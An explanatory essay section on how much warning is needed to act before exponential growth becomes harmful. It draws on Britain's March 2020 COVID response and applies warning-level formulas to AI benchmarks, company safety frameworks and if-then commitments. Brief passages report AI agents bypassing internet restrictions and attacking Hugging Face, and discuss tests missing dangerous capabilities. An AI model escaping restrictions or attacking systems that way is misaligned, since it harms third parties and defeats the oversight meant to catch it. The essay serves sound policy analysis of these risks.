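Data delay is the age of the newest figures, and confirmation is the time it takes to be sure the growth is real. Then someone has to decide what to do, carry it out and wait for it to work. Committee decisions and procurement don't get any quicker when growth is faster. With the noise assumed in the earlier examples, confirming growth with a four-month doubling time took seven months, which would leave the fraud team nine months for everything else.

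### Britain in March 2020

The UK's first COVID-19 wave is the best-documented case of a government running out of time in this way. In early March, SAGE, the scientific group that advises the government in emergencies, was working with a doubling time of 4.6 days, according to its secretariat's *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2020). The actual doubling time was shorter. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before restrictions, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days.

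Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the country had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by about 12 March 2020, and that people could not grasp how quickly such numbers would become very large. The speed depends heavily on the doubling time. Over 30 days, 590 cases grow to 54,000 if they double every 4.6 days, and to 600,000 if they double every three days.

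The reported cases were also out of date. In julesandjames' blog post *Vallance vs Vallance vs SAGE* (2023), climate scientist James Annan works through the consequences. An infection took about 12 days to appear in the figures as a positive test, so 100 reported cases meant 100 infections 12 days earlier. If infections doubled every three days, they had since grown to 1,600, a level they would take another eight days to reach if they doubled every five. Anyone who corrected the doubling time from five days to three therefore had eight days less to act than they had thought, even before accounting for the faster growth to come.

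The next table follows infections from the day they occurred to the day when a response to them could relieve intensive care.

| Part of the response time | In March 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Data delay | From infection to a reported test result | 12 |
| Confirmation | From the modelling group's estimate of 3 to 5 days (20 March) to SAGE's acceptance of a similar figure (23 March) | 3 |
| Decision | Ministers ordered the lockdown on 23 March | under 1 |
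| Action | The first full day of lockdown was 24 March | 1 |
| Effect | Until fewer patients entered intensive care | 14 to 21 |

The total is 30 to 37 days, or ten to twelve doublings at three days each. The table understates the government's delay, because it counts confirmation time only from when the official modellers revised their estimate.

*Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), a note by SAGE's modelling group, SPI-M-O, describes the last delay, between introducing a measure and seeing its effect. The effect shows up in confirmed cases sooner than in intensive care numbers. Pellis and colleagues put the delay at nine days or more, since people took about five days to develop symptoms and about five more to reach hospital. With cases doubling every three days, they could grow eightfold before anyone could see whether a measure had worked.

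Meeting records published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry show that on 18 March SAGE expected reliable data on existing measures to take two to three weeks, too long to inform the decision on further ones. Faster data would have helped. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an outbreak in which restrictions respond automatically to case counts. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

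### London's intensive care beds

On the same day, Whitty sent the prime minister a calculation equivalent to the lead-time formula. London had 800 intensive care beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them. If the number of patients doubled every five days, the beds would run out after three doublings, or 15 days. If it doubled every three days, they would run out in nine days.

New restrictions needed 14 to 21 days to affect admissions, so even on the slower estimate they would probably come too late to keep patients within the 800 beds. Two days later, the modelling group also thought London was very likely to exceed its capacity by the end of the month, even if more measures began that day.

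More beds could still help, but each extra doubling of demand requires doubling the number of beds. The health service was aiming for about 3,100 ventilated beds in London, nearly four times as many as before. That would cover just under two doublings, or just under six days if demand doubled every three days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues found a similarly short delay nationally in *UK covid-19 predictions*, a note written on 20 March. Raising capacity from 4,000 intensive care beds to 7,000 would mean the health service was overwhelmed in ten days instead of seven or eight.

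London as a whole did not run out of intensive care beds, partly because hospitals opened many more and partly because growth slowed. The projections assumed no slowdown, so this outcome does not make them wrong. If growth had not slowed, the government would have had no time to spare.

### What was a week worth?

Locking down one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000, according to a November 2025 statement by Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (*Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*). The percentage comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which modelled infections by age and region, in care homes and in hospitals. The model estimated 48,600 deaths up to 1 July 2020 with the actual lockdown date, 25,600 (95% interval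 15,900 to 38,400) with a lockdown one week earlier, and 132,800 with a lockdown one week later.

A week of three-day doublings multiplies an epidemic by five, so one might expect a fifth of the deaths, about 9,700, which is well outside the interval. The obvious explanation is that the epidemic had already slowed. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March, a week before the lockdown. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, divided England's confirmed cases into three periods:

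| Period | Daily growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before measures showed in the data | 1.21 | 3.6 days |
| After the voluntary measures | 1.06 | 12 days |
| After the lockdown | 0.96 | cases halved every 17 days |

If the lockdown had come a week earlier, the epidemic would have had one less week of growth at 6% a day. That rate multiplies cases by 1.5 in a week, so there would have been a third fewer cases.

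But the 48% estimate comes from moving both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, as Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, confirmed to the Office for Statistics Regulation (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Moving both removes a week of unrestrained growth. Arnold and colleagues simulated the same change and found 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths. Their result follows almost directly from the growth factor, because 1.21⁷ is 3.8, and dividing cases by 3.8 removes 74% of them. The slowdown before the lockdown therefore cannot explain why Knock and colleagues found only a halving.

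Care homes, which accounted for 28% of deaths by August, may explain part of the gap. In the model of Knock and colleagues, infections in care homes kept rising after the lockdown had reduced them elsewhere. If earlier measures had left care-home deaths unchanged and divided all others by 3.8, total deaths would have fallen by 53%. That is close to the published figure, but the assumption is too strong, because fewer infections in the community would also have meant fewer staff carrying the virus into the homes. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two models represent early growth. Arnold and colleagues use a single national growth factor and a fixed ratio of deaths to cases, which is easy to check but leaves out differences between regions and age groups.

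The regulator also objected to the inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the reduction. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry conceded that the word was too definitive but maintained that its finding on timing rested on all the evidence. That position is reasonable. The two models differ on whether acting a week earlier would have prevented half the deaths or nearly three-quarters, but either effect is very large for seven days. Acting earlier would also have shortened the restrictions. Arnold and colleagues estimate that the country could have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69.

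### When did the advisers know?

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee in July 2020 that SAGE changed its advice in mid-March because it saw cases doubling every three days instead of every six or seven. He later told the inquiry that new figures over the weekend of 14 and 15 March showed a larger and faster-growing epidemic. If so, ministers waited a week after learning how little time they had.

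Annan disputes this in a letter to the inquiry, published on his blog julesandjames (2023). SAGE's minutes of 16 March give a doubling time of five to six days, and Vallance said five on television that evening. The minutes of 18 March still give five to seven days as a reasonable estimate. A figure as low as three days first appears in the modelling group's note of 20 March, and SAGE's minutes do not give three to four days until 23 March. Annan suspects that Vallance confused two weekends.

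The records published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry support Annan's dates. On 20 March, Whitty was still telling ministers that the doubling time was four to five days. The next day, Vallance reported slightly under five days, and someone at the meeting objected that deaths and intensive care cases were not doubling at that rate. Whitty had just told the meeting that London had 193 patients in intensive care, up from 143 the day before. That increase corresponds to a doubling time of 2.3 days, though one day's change is weak evidence.

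Vallance may still be right about the number of infections. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than the earlier estimate. If it was four times higher, the epidemic was two doublings further along, which meant ten days less lead time even if cases doubled only every five days. Advisers could therefore have become much more alarmed that weekend without changing their estimate of the doubling time. But this does not support his account to the committee, which attributed the change in advice to the doubling time.

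The wrong figure also persisted because published estimates of six to seven days came mostly from the early outbreak in Wuhan, a problem that could recur elsewhere. In their March note, Pellis and colleagues suggested that cases grew more slowly there than in the epidemic as a whole because many infected people had left the city for the Chinese New Year. They had not tested this idea, but argued that the explanation did not matter because the doubling time in the UK and most EU countries appeared to be under three days.

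### How long do AI benchmarks last?

For AI, the time between the first measurable scores and saturation can be less than a year. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. In between, Epoch AI corrected the test, replacing its 50 problems with a set of 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. An S-curve through both scores doubles about every six weeks at first and takes nine months to rise from 10% to 90%.

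Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Anyone who first noticed the growth from the July result had six weeks before the best score doubled. Astra also scored 99.9% on 3 September when it ran with context-management software designed by OpenAI, so it is debatable whether the test is already saturated.

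Both tests saturated much faster than METR's time horizon doubles. A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty, and steadily improving models can cross that range quickly. Companies may also improve their models on a test once it becomes prominent. The time to saturation therefore shows how long each test remained useful as a warning, which may be very different from the time until models can do serious harm.

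OpenAI's risk ratings relate more directly to harm. The company rates a model High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* treated that model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the first Critical model seven months later, on 1 September. The actual time between models reaching these two levels of ability could be longer or shorter, because the February rating was a precaution and OpenAI said in early August that it could not rule out Critical.

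### Years for laws, days for pauses

The next table compares these periods with the time from a law's first proposal to the date its duties apply. The last column shows how many times a capability that doubles every four months would double in each period.

| Change | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, from 0.5% to 62.7% | under 6 months | under 1.5 |
| OpenAI's cyber rating, from High to Critical | 7 months | 1.7 |
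| FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months | 3.5 |
| New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI | 22 months | 5.5 |
| Illinois' House Bill 3773 on AI in employment | 34 months | 8.6 |
| EU AI Act, first bans | 45 months | 11 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | 79 months | 20 |

New York's act, the fastest of the three, began as a bill in March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A capability could grow 45-fold in that time. The Illinois bill dates from February 2023, and employers have had to comply since January 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans applied in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according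 to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

These times are for ordinary legislation, which includes consultation and a period for firms to prepare. Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power. The UK could order a lockdown within days because it relied on existing public health law, though Hallett found that this reduced parliamentary scrutiny and led to confusing rules. How much warning a government needs about AI therefore depends on whether it already has the power to stop a dangerous deployment. If it must first pass a law, none of the benchmarks above would have given it enough warning.

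Companies can stop their own work much sooner. After an OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026, the company stopped the affected training run. By 25 September, it had said it would pause all other tool-using work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

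Even when a company stops quickly, its whole response can be slow. OpenAI's August pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The data delay alone was about a week, and the harm had already happened. A company's pause also leaves its competitors free to continue, and the company chooses when to end it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

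### Where the comparison with an epidemic fails

In March 2020 Whitty knew the harmful level because hospital beds can be counted. Nobody knows at what time horizon or benchmark score an AI system becomes able to cause a given disaster, so H in the lead-time formula is a guess. If growth is exponential with a doubling time of four months, guessing H four times too high adds two doublings, or eight months, to the estimated lead time, so there can seem to be time left when there is none.

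Unlike an infection, a high test score does no harm by itself. People first have to obtain the system and misuse it, and they may need equipment or access that AI does not provide. These steps can add months to the lead time, but there is no extra time if an AI system causes damage during its own testing, as happened at Hugging Face.

Pausing AI development also works differently from a lockdown. A company that stops a training run stops that model's progress at once, while people infected before a lockdown continue to fall ill for weeks after it begins. But a pause doesn't reduce existing capabilities the way a successful lockdown reduces infections. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that define it), others can keep copies and continue to use and adapt them.

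Britain could also learn from Italy, which Pellis and colleagues estimated on 20 March was two weeks ahead. The same growth had already filled hospitals there, and strict measures had so far only halved the growth rate. For the most advanced AI, the nearest equivalent is companies' unreleased models. A government that could see their test results would learn about new capabilities before release, perhaps by a few months. That is only one or two doublings, but the delay in getting data is easier to shorten than the time it takes to pass a law.

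## How should warning levels be set so that action comes in time?

Early access to companies' test results helps a government only if it has decided which result should make it act. A warning level is such a value: when a measured quantity reaches it, the response begins. Turning the lead-time formula round gives

warning level = H · 2^(−(test interval + response time)/T)

where H is the harmful level and T the doubling time. The test interval matters because a quantity can pass the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will notice until the next one.

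The bank's fraud team, for example, can handle at most 1,600 scam calls a month. Suppose it counts them every three months and then needs six months to confirm a rise, buy a call-screening system and get it working, for a total of nine months.

| Doubling time | Warning level, share of harmful level | Scam calls a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 46% | 730 |
| 4 months | 21% | 340 |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 200 |

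The same shares apply to any quantity that doubles. If the harmful level were a time horizon of a month's work (167 hours), the warning level with a four-month doubling time would be 35 hours. The ECI rises roughly along a straight line, so a planner instead subtracts the expected growth from the harmful level. At 14 points a year, nine months' growth is 10.5 points.

More frequent tests allow a higher warning level. If the fraud team counted calls every month, the total would fall to seven months and the warning level would rise from 21% to 30% of the harmful level. The team could then gather more evidence before spending money.

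If the response is slow, the warning level may have to be set too low to be useful. New York's frontier AI act took effect 22 months after it was introduced as a bill. With a doubling time of four months, a government that needed that long would have to start at 2% of the harmful level, where most tests would register nothing. It would do better to pass the law beforehand, so that it only had to issue an order later. If it then tested quarterly and took three months to respond, the warning level would be 35% of the harmful level.

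### Why the margin should assume fast growth

In the earlier example with six model releases over a year, the fitted doubling time was four months, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 9 months. A planner who needs nine months to act and uses the four-month estimate will leave a margin of 2.25 doublings. That margin will be too short about half the time, because the true growth rate is as likely to be above the estimate as below it. At the fast end of the interval, nine months is 3.5 doublings, so the warning level falls to 9%.

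For most serious harms, underestimating the doubling time does less damage than overestimating it. If the planner assumes four months and the true doubling time is three, the response comes more than two months late, when the quantity is already 1.7 times the harmful level. If the planner assumes three months and the true doubling time is eight, the response is ready 15 months early, and someone pays for safeguards before they are needed.

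It isn't always worth setting the margin at the very end of the interval. If each doubling of missing margin is nine times as bad as each doubling of surplus margin, the best choice on average is a margin with a 90% chance of being long enough. In this example that is 2.9 doublings, or a warning level of 13%.

Past data may also be a poor guide to the fastest plausible growth. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think it quite possible that soon after AI systems took over AI research, AI software would double every few days instead of every few months. At five days per doubling, nine months' notice would require a warning 54 doublings ahead, so no warning level could give enough notice. They propose monitoring the acceleration. Companies would commit not to build systems that speed up software progress beyond, say, five times its recent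 pace without specific precautions, and would look for signs that the pace was coming within a safety margin of that limit.

### Act now or wait for one more measurement?

The warning level is also the highest reading at which a planner can wait for one more test and still respond in time. If the planner has used a cautious doubling time, waiting at or below this level adds no harm and is the right choice, however alarming the trend looks.

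Above the warning level, waiting has a price. Let p be the probability that the growth is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the harm that one more test interval of delay will add if the growth is real. Acting now wastes C with probability 1 − p, while waiting costs L with probability p. It is therefore better to act now if

p · L > (1 − p) · C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the bank counted just under 200 scam calls a month last quarter and counts 400 now. If it orders the screening system today, the system will be ready in six months, when calls reach 1,600 a month. If it waits for another count, the system will arrive three months later. By then calls will have risen to 3,200 a month, and the team will have been unable to handle a total of about 2,100 calls. At an average loss of $2,000 each, L is $4.2 million. The system costs $3 million, which the bank will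 have wasted if the count rose only because a new button in its app made calls easier to report.

The bank should therefore act now if it thinks the growth is more than 42% likely to be real. At 60%, the expected waste from acting is $1.2 million and the expected loss from waiting is $2.5 million. At 30%, the expected waste is $2.1 million and the expected loss is $1.3 million, so the bank should wait.

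The rule depends on the next count settling the question. If the button will distort that count too, waiting achieves little, and the bank should either act at a lower probability or find a better measure. The bank also needs a realistic value for p. In the earlier calculation, an alarm with a typical false alarm rate raised the probability of an acceleration from 10% to only 21%. At that probability, acting at once would be justified only if delay cost almost four times as much as a needless response.

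For a possible catastrophe, L may be a hundred times C or more, which puts the threshold for acting at a probability of 1% or lower. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, so almost any fluctuation in the data could justify acting. The calculation is most useful for recurring harms with costs that people can estimate.

### If-then commitments

A company that applies such a rule only after a worrying result will be tempted to choose a low value for p. An if-then commitment sets the response in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the form: if an AI model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment or development until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire. He helped develop the idea with METR, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through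 his spouse.

In his main example, the tripwire is a model that could guide a non-specialist towards building and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. The developer could then offer the model only where determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

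No one can safely run the experiment that would show whether a model has crossed this line. Volunteers could attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests, such as questions about biology, are far easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be close. Commitments can include a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest the tripwire is near. This buffer serves the same purpose as the margin in the warning-level formula, although Karnofsky does not calculate its size.

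People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree on if-then commitments, which set out what should happen if it does. These commitments also give a company a reason to start work on security years ahead. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky proposes six capabilities that might deserve such preparation, but he does not recommend if-then commitments for every risk. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and he thinks people may handle them best by noticing and reacting. For harms of this kind, such as scam calls and AI-generated abuse images, a warning level based on the number of incidents is more practical than a tripwire.

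### Anthropic's testing intervals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closest to the formula. The company planned to test its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It aimed to make the tests trigger when effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. Growth between tests could use up a factor of four of this sixfold buffer, and the remaining factor of 1.5 allowed training to continue while the tests ran. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth in a year to illustrate the pace of progress. At that pace, the interval between tests would last 7.6 months and the rest of the buffer 2.2 months. Those 2.2 months are enough for a company that can stop training at once, but not for one that still has to develop its safeguards.

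In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress from its teams, which are harder for outsiders to check than a number. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened a separate time limit, which covers improvements made after the main training run, from three months to six. The company said that the shorter limit had made teams test often instead of improving their tests, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Both reasons are credible, but less frequent tests require a larger margin. At a four-month doubling time, a capability grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

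Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A report can describe the situation 30 days before publication, so its contents may be seven months old before the next one appears. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon nearly quadruples in that period. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This can shorten the delay considerably, but the 30 days begin only once the company has made that determination.

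Under one of the new thresholds, Anthropic would regard AI research as automated if, among other conditions, it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the work. METR's figure of 1.9 for the company shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. METR used a different baseline, so its figure does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but even a year after the change began, the interval around that figure extended well above and below 2. A company that waited for proof of a doubling would be late, so it is important that the policy also counts expected progress.

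### Alert thresholds and levels that nobody can rule out

Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to run early warning tests often enough to give notice before a model reaches one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds an alert threshold to these tests. This is the right structure, and how much notice it gives depends on where the company sets the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment of the April 2026 version, finds the framework improved but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

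According to The Decoder, OpenAI must secure a model it rates High in capability before deploying it, while a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and management decides.

OpenAI treats a model as having reached a level when it cannot rule this out. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, one day after deciding that it could not rule this out for Astra and days after the tests. This rule removes most of the confirmation time from the response. It amounts to acting at a low p, which makes sense when a delay could do great harm.

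OpenAI's Critical level does not provide time to build safeguards, because the company acts only when a model may already have the dangerous capability. Harm can also occur below that level, since the attack on Hugging Face happened before the company had rated any model Critical. By mid-August OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

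### How long can a dangerous capability go unnoticed?

Even a well-placed warning level fails if the tests overlook what a model can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, calculate how long this might last. They put dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity k, which is high where there are many good tests. If k is constant, the true level is y and the threshold is y*, then

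P(tests have missed the crossing) = exp(−k · (y − y*))

In the examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and the true level rises by 1 each period. The delays in the table are averages over only the cases where the tests detect the crossing.

| Sensitivity of the tests | Average delay | Crossing still undetected at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 periods | under 0.01% |
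| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 periods | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 periods | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 periods | 41% |

In the last two rows, the testers have good or moderate tests for dangers up to just past the threshold and almost none for greater dangers. The average delay hardly changes, because tests that do not detect the crossing soon will probably never detect it. If the threshold lies in the range with poor tests, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

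A planner should add the delay to the response time. If one period in the model were one doubling time, an average delay of 1.5 periods would lower the warning level in the nine-month example from 21% to about 7%.

Bova and colleagues advise dividing a limited budget between tests close to current capabilities and tests for greater dangers. Testers who write only tests for current capabilities will fall further and further behind if AI models improve faster than expected. Testers who focus on a distant threshold cannot see models approaching it, and a government may cut their funding because nothing seems to be happening. Bova and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that tests never report a danger that isn't there, and they concede that they cannot easily infer the parameter k from real tests. The numbers are illustrative, but the argument for testing beyond the threshold does not depend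 on them.

### False alarms

A low warning level produces more false alarms, and officials who have responded to several of them may ignore the next alarm. This harm is serious and should be counted in C along with the money. Its size depends on what response an alarm triggers. If the first alarm leads only to a repeat of the test within two weeks, people can tolerate several false alarms a year, especially if the testers have announced how many to expect by chance. An alarm that halts a product launch has to be much more reliable.

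Bova and colleagues describe how staff close to a deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then try to justify the dismissal, so the team that wants to release a model should not decide whether an alarm about it was false.

### Rules that come too early

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Society can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. A low warning level moves the decision earlier, when change is easier but less is known about the harm.

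An early rule in Anthropic's policy turned out to be a poor fit. In 2023, the company made a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly because it wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats. A year later, it decided that the ability did not require those safeguards at the level it had first considered, and made it a checkpoint for further tests instead.

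Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Karnofsky (2024) similarly suggests that releasing risk-management practices early and then improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, so revision is possible. Some preparations are also useful whatever the danger turns out to be, which makes them good candidates for the lowest warning levels. Protecting model weights from theft helps against many threats, and a legal right to see test results doesn't commit a government to any particular rule.

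### Commitments that give way

Frequent revision makes it easier for a company to abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Since 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the company's new safety roadmap are also not hard commitments. OpenAI made a similar change earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, although it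 had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but its conditions for a delay make one unlikely. A company rarely has clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Outsiders can no longer predict from a test result what the company will do, and making that prediction possible was the main benefit of an if-then commitment.

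Karnofsky expected this problem. He wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. He also suggested an explicit escape clause for when a developer outside the scheme is close to overtaking those inside it. Such a clause is better than quietly abandoning the commitments, but it still lets the least careful developer decide when they end. Only a rule that binds all the leading developers removes the incentive to drop commitments to keep up with competitors.

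### Will any signal command agreement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no signal will ever make everyone agree that the time to act has come. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke entered a waiting room. About three-quarters of the people who sat there alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. He argued that a fire alarm helps because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable. He expected no equivalent for AI, and predicted that people would still be saying dangerous systems were decades away shortly before those systems arrived.

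Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, replied in 2021 that groups often deal with risks that have no alarm. As evidence accumulates and respected people speak out, taking precautions gradually becomes less embarrassing. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to frame the problem as waiting for one decisive alarm.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives Yudkowsky less support than it first seems to. It lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive or that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and argues that developers should now behave as if they had made these commitments. But nobody had agreed to them, and conditions like "some degree of agentic capabilities" are so loose that people would have disputed whether models had met them.

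*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from around the start of 2025, rightly names in advance the signs that would distinguish fast progress from slow. Some are easy to check, such as whether spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically, but people could easily disagree about others, such as whether AI agents can work in "open" environments. A usable warning level needs a number, a data source and a named person who must act. A regulator needs agreement on that level only from the people who have to carry out the response, even if Yudkowsky is right that the whole world will never agree on one.

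### Small steps or one large one?

A planner can also assign different responses to different levels. An April 2026 update to Google DeepMind (2025) moves in this direction by introducing Tracked Capability Levels, which should reveal less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic concedes in its policy that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible for automated research.

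The formula gives each step its own warning level. The next table assumes a three-month doubling time and quarterly tests.

| Step | Response time | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Develop stronger safeguards | 9 months | 6% |
| Restrict the model to vetted users | 3 months | 25% |
| Withdraw the model | a few days | about 50% |

The slowest step has to begin first, and here it also disrupts users least. A single response combining all three steps would have to start at 6%, so users would lose the model about nine months earlier than necessary. Many of these withdrawals would also turn out to be mistakes, because the evidence is weakest at low levels.

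Preparing can also be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the bank gets 400 scam calls a month, there is a 30% chance that the growth is real, and the bank could spend $300,000 now on designing its screening system. If this cut the later installation from six months to three, the bank could wait for the next count and still be ready before calls passed 1,600. The bank would have a 70% chance of wasting the design money, an expected loss of $210,000, compared with $1.3 million for waiting without preparing and $2.1 million for ordering the whole system now. Even if the chance that the growth is real were 60%, preparing would be cheaper than ordering everything at once.

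Responding in small steps can fail when growth is very fast. If a capability doubles every month, it can rise from 6% to 50% of the harmful level between two quarterly tests. The plan must allow officials to skip milder measures and take the strongest one justified by the latest test result.

Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be made in small, reversible steps. Publishing weights therefore needs a much larger safety margin than granting limited access, and the margin should allow for capabilities that others may add later.

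Reversible measures should include a condition for ending them, such as two consecutive tests below the warning level. Without one, companies will expect a temporary restriction to become permanent and will resist it from the start.
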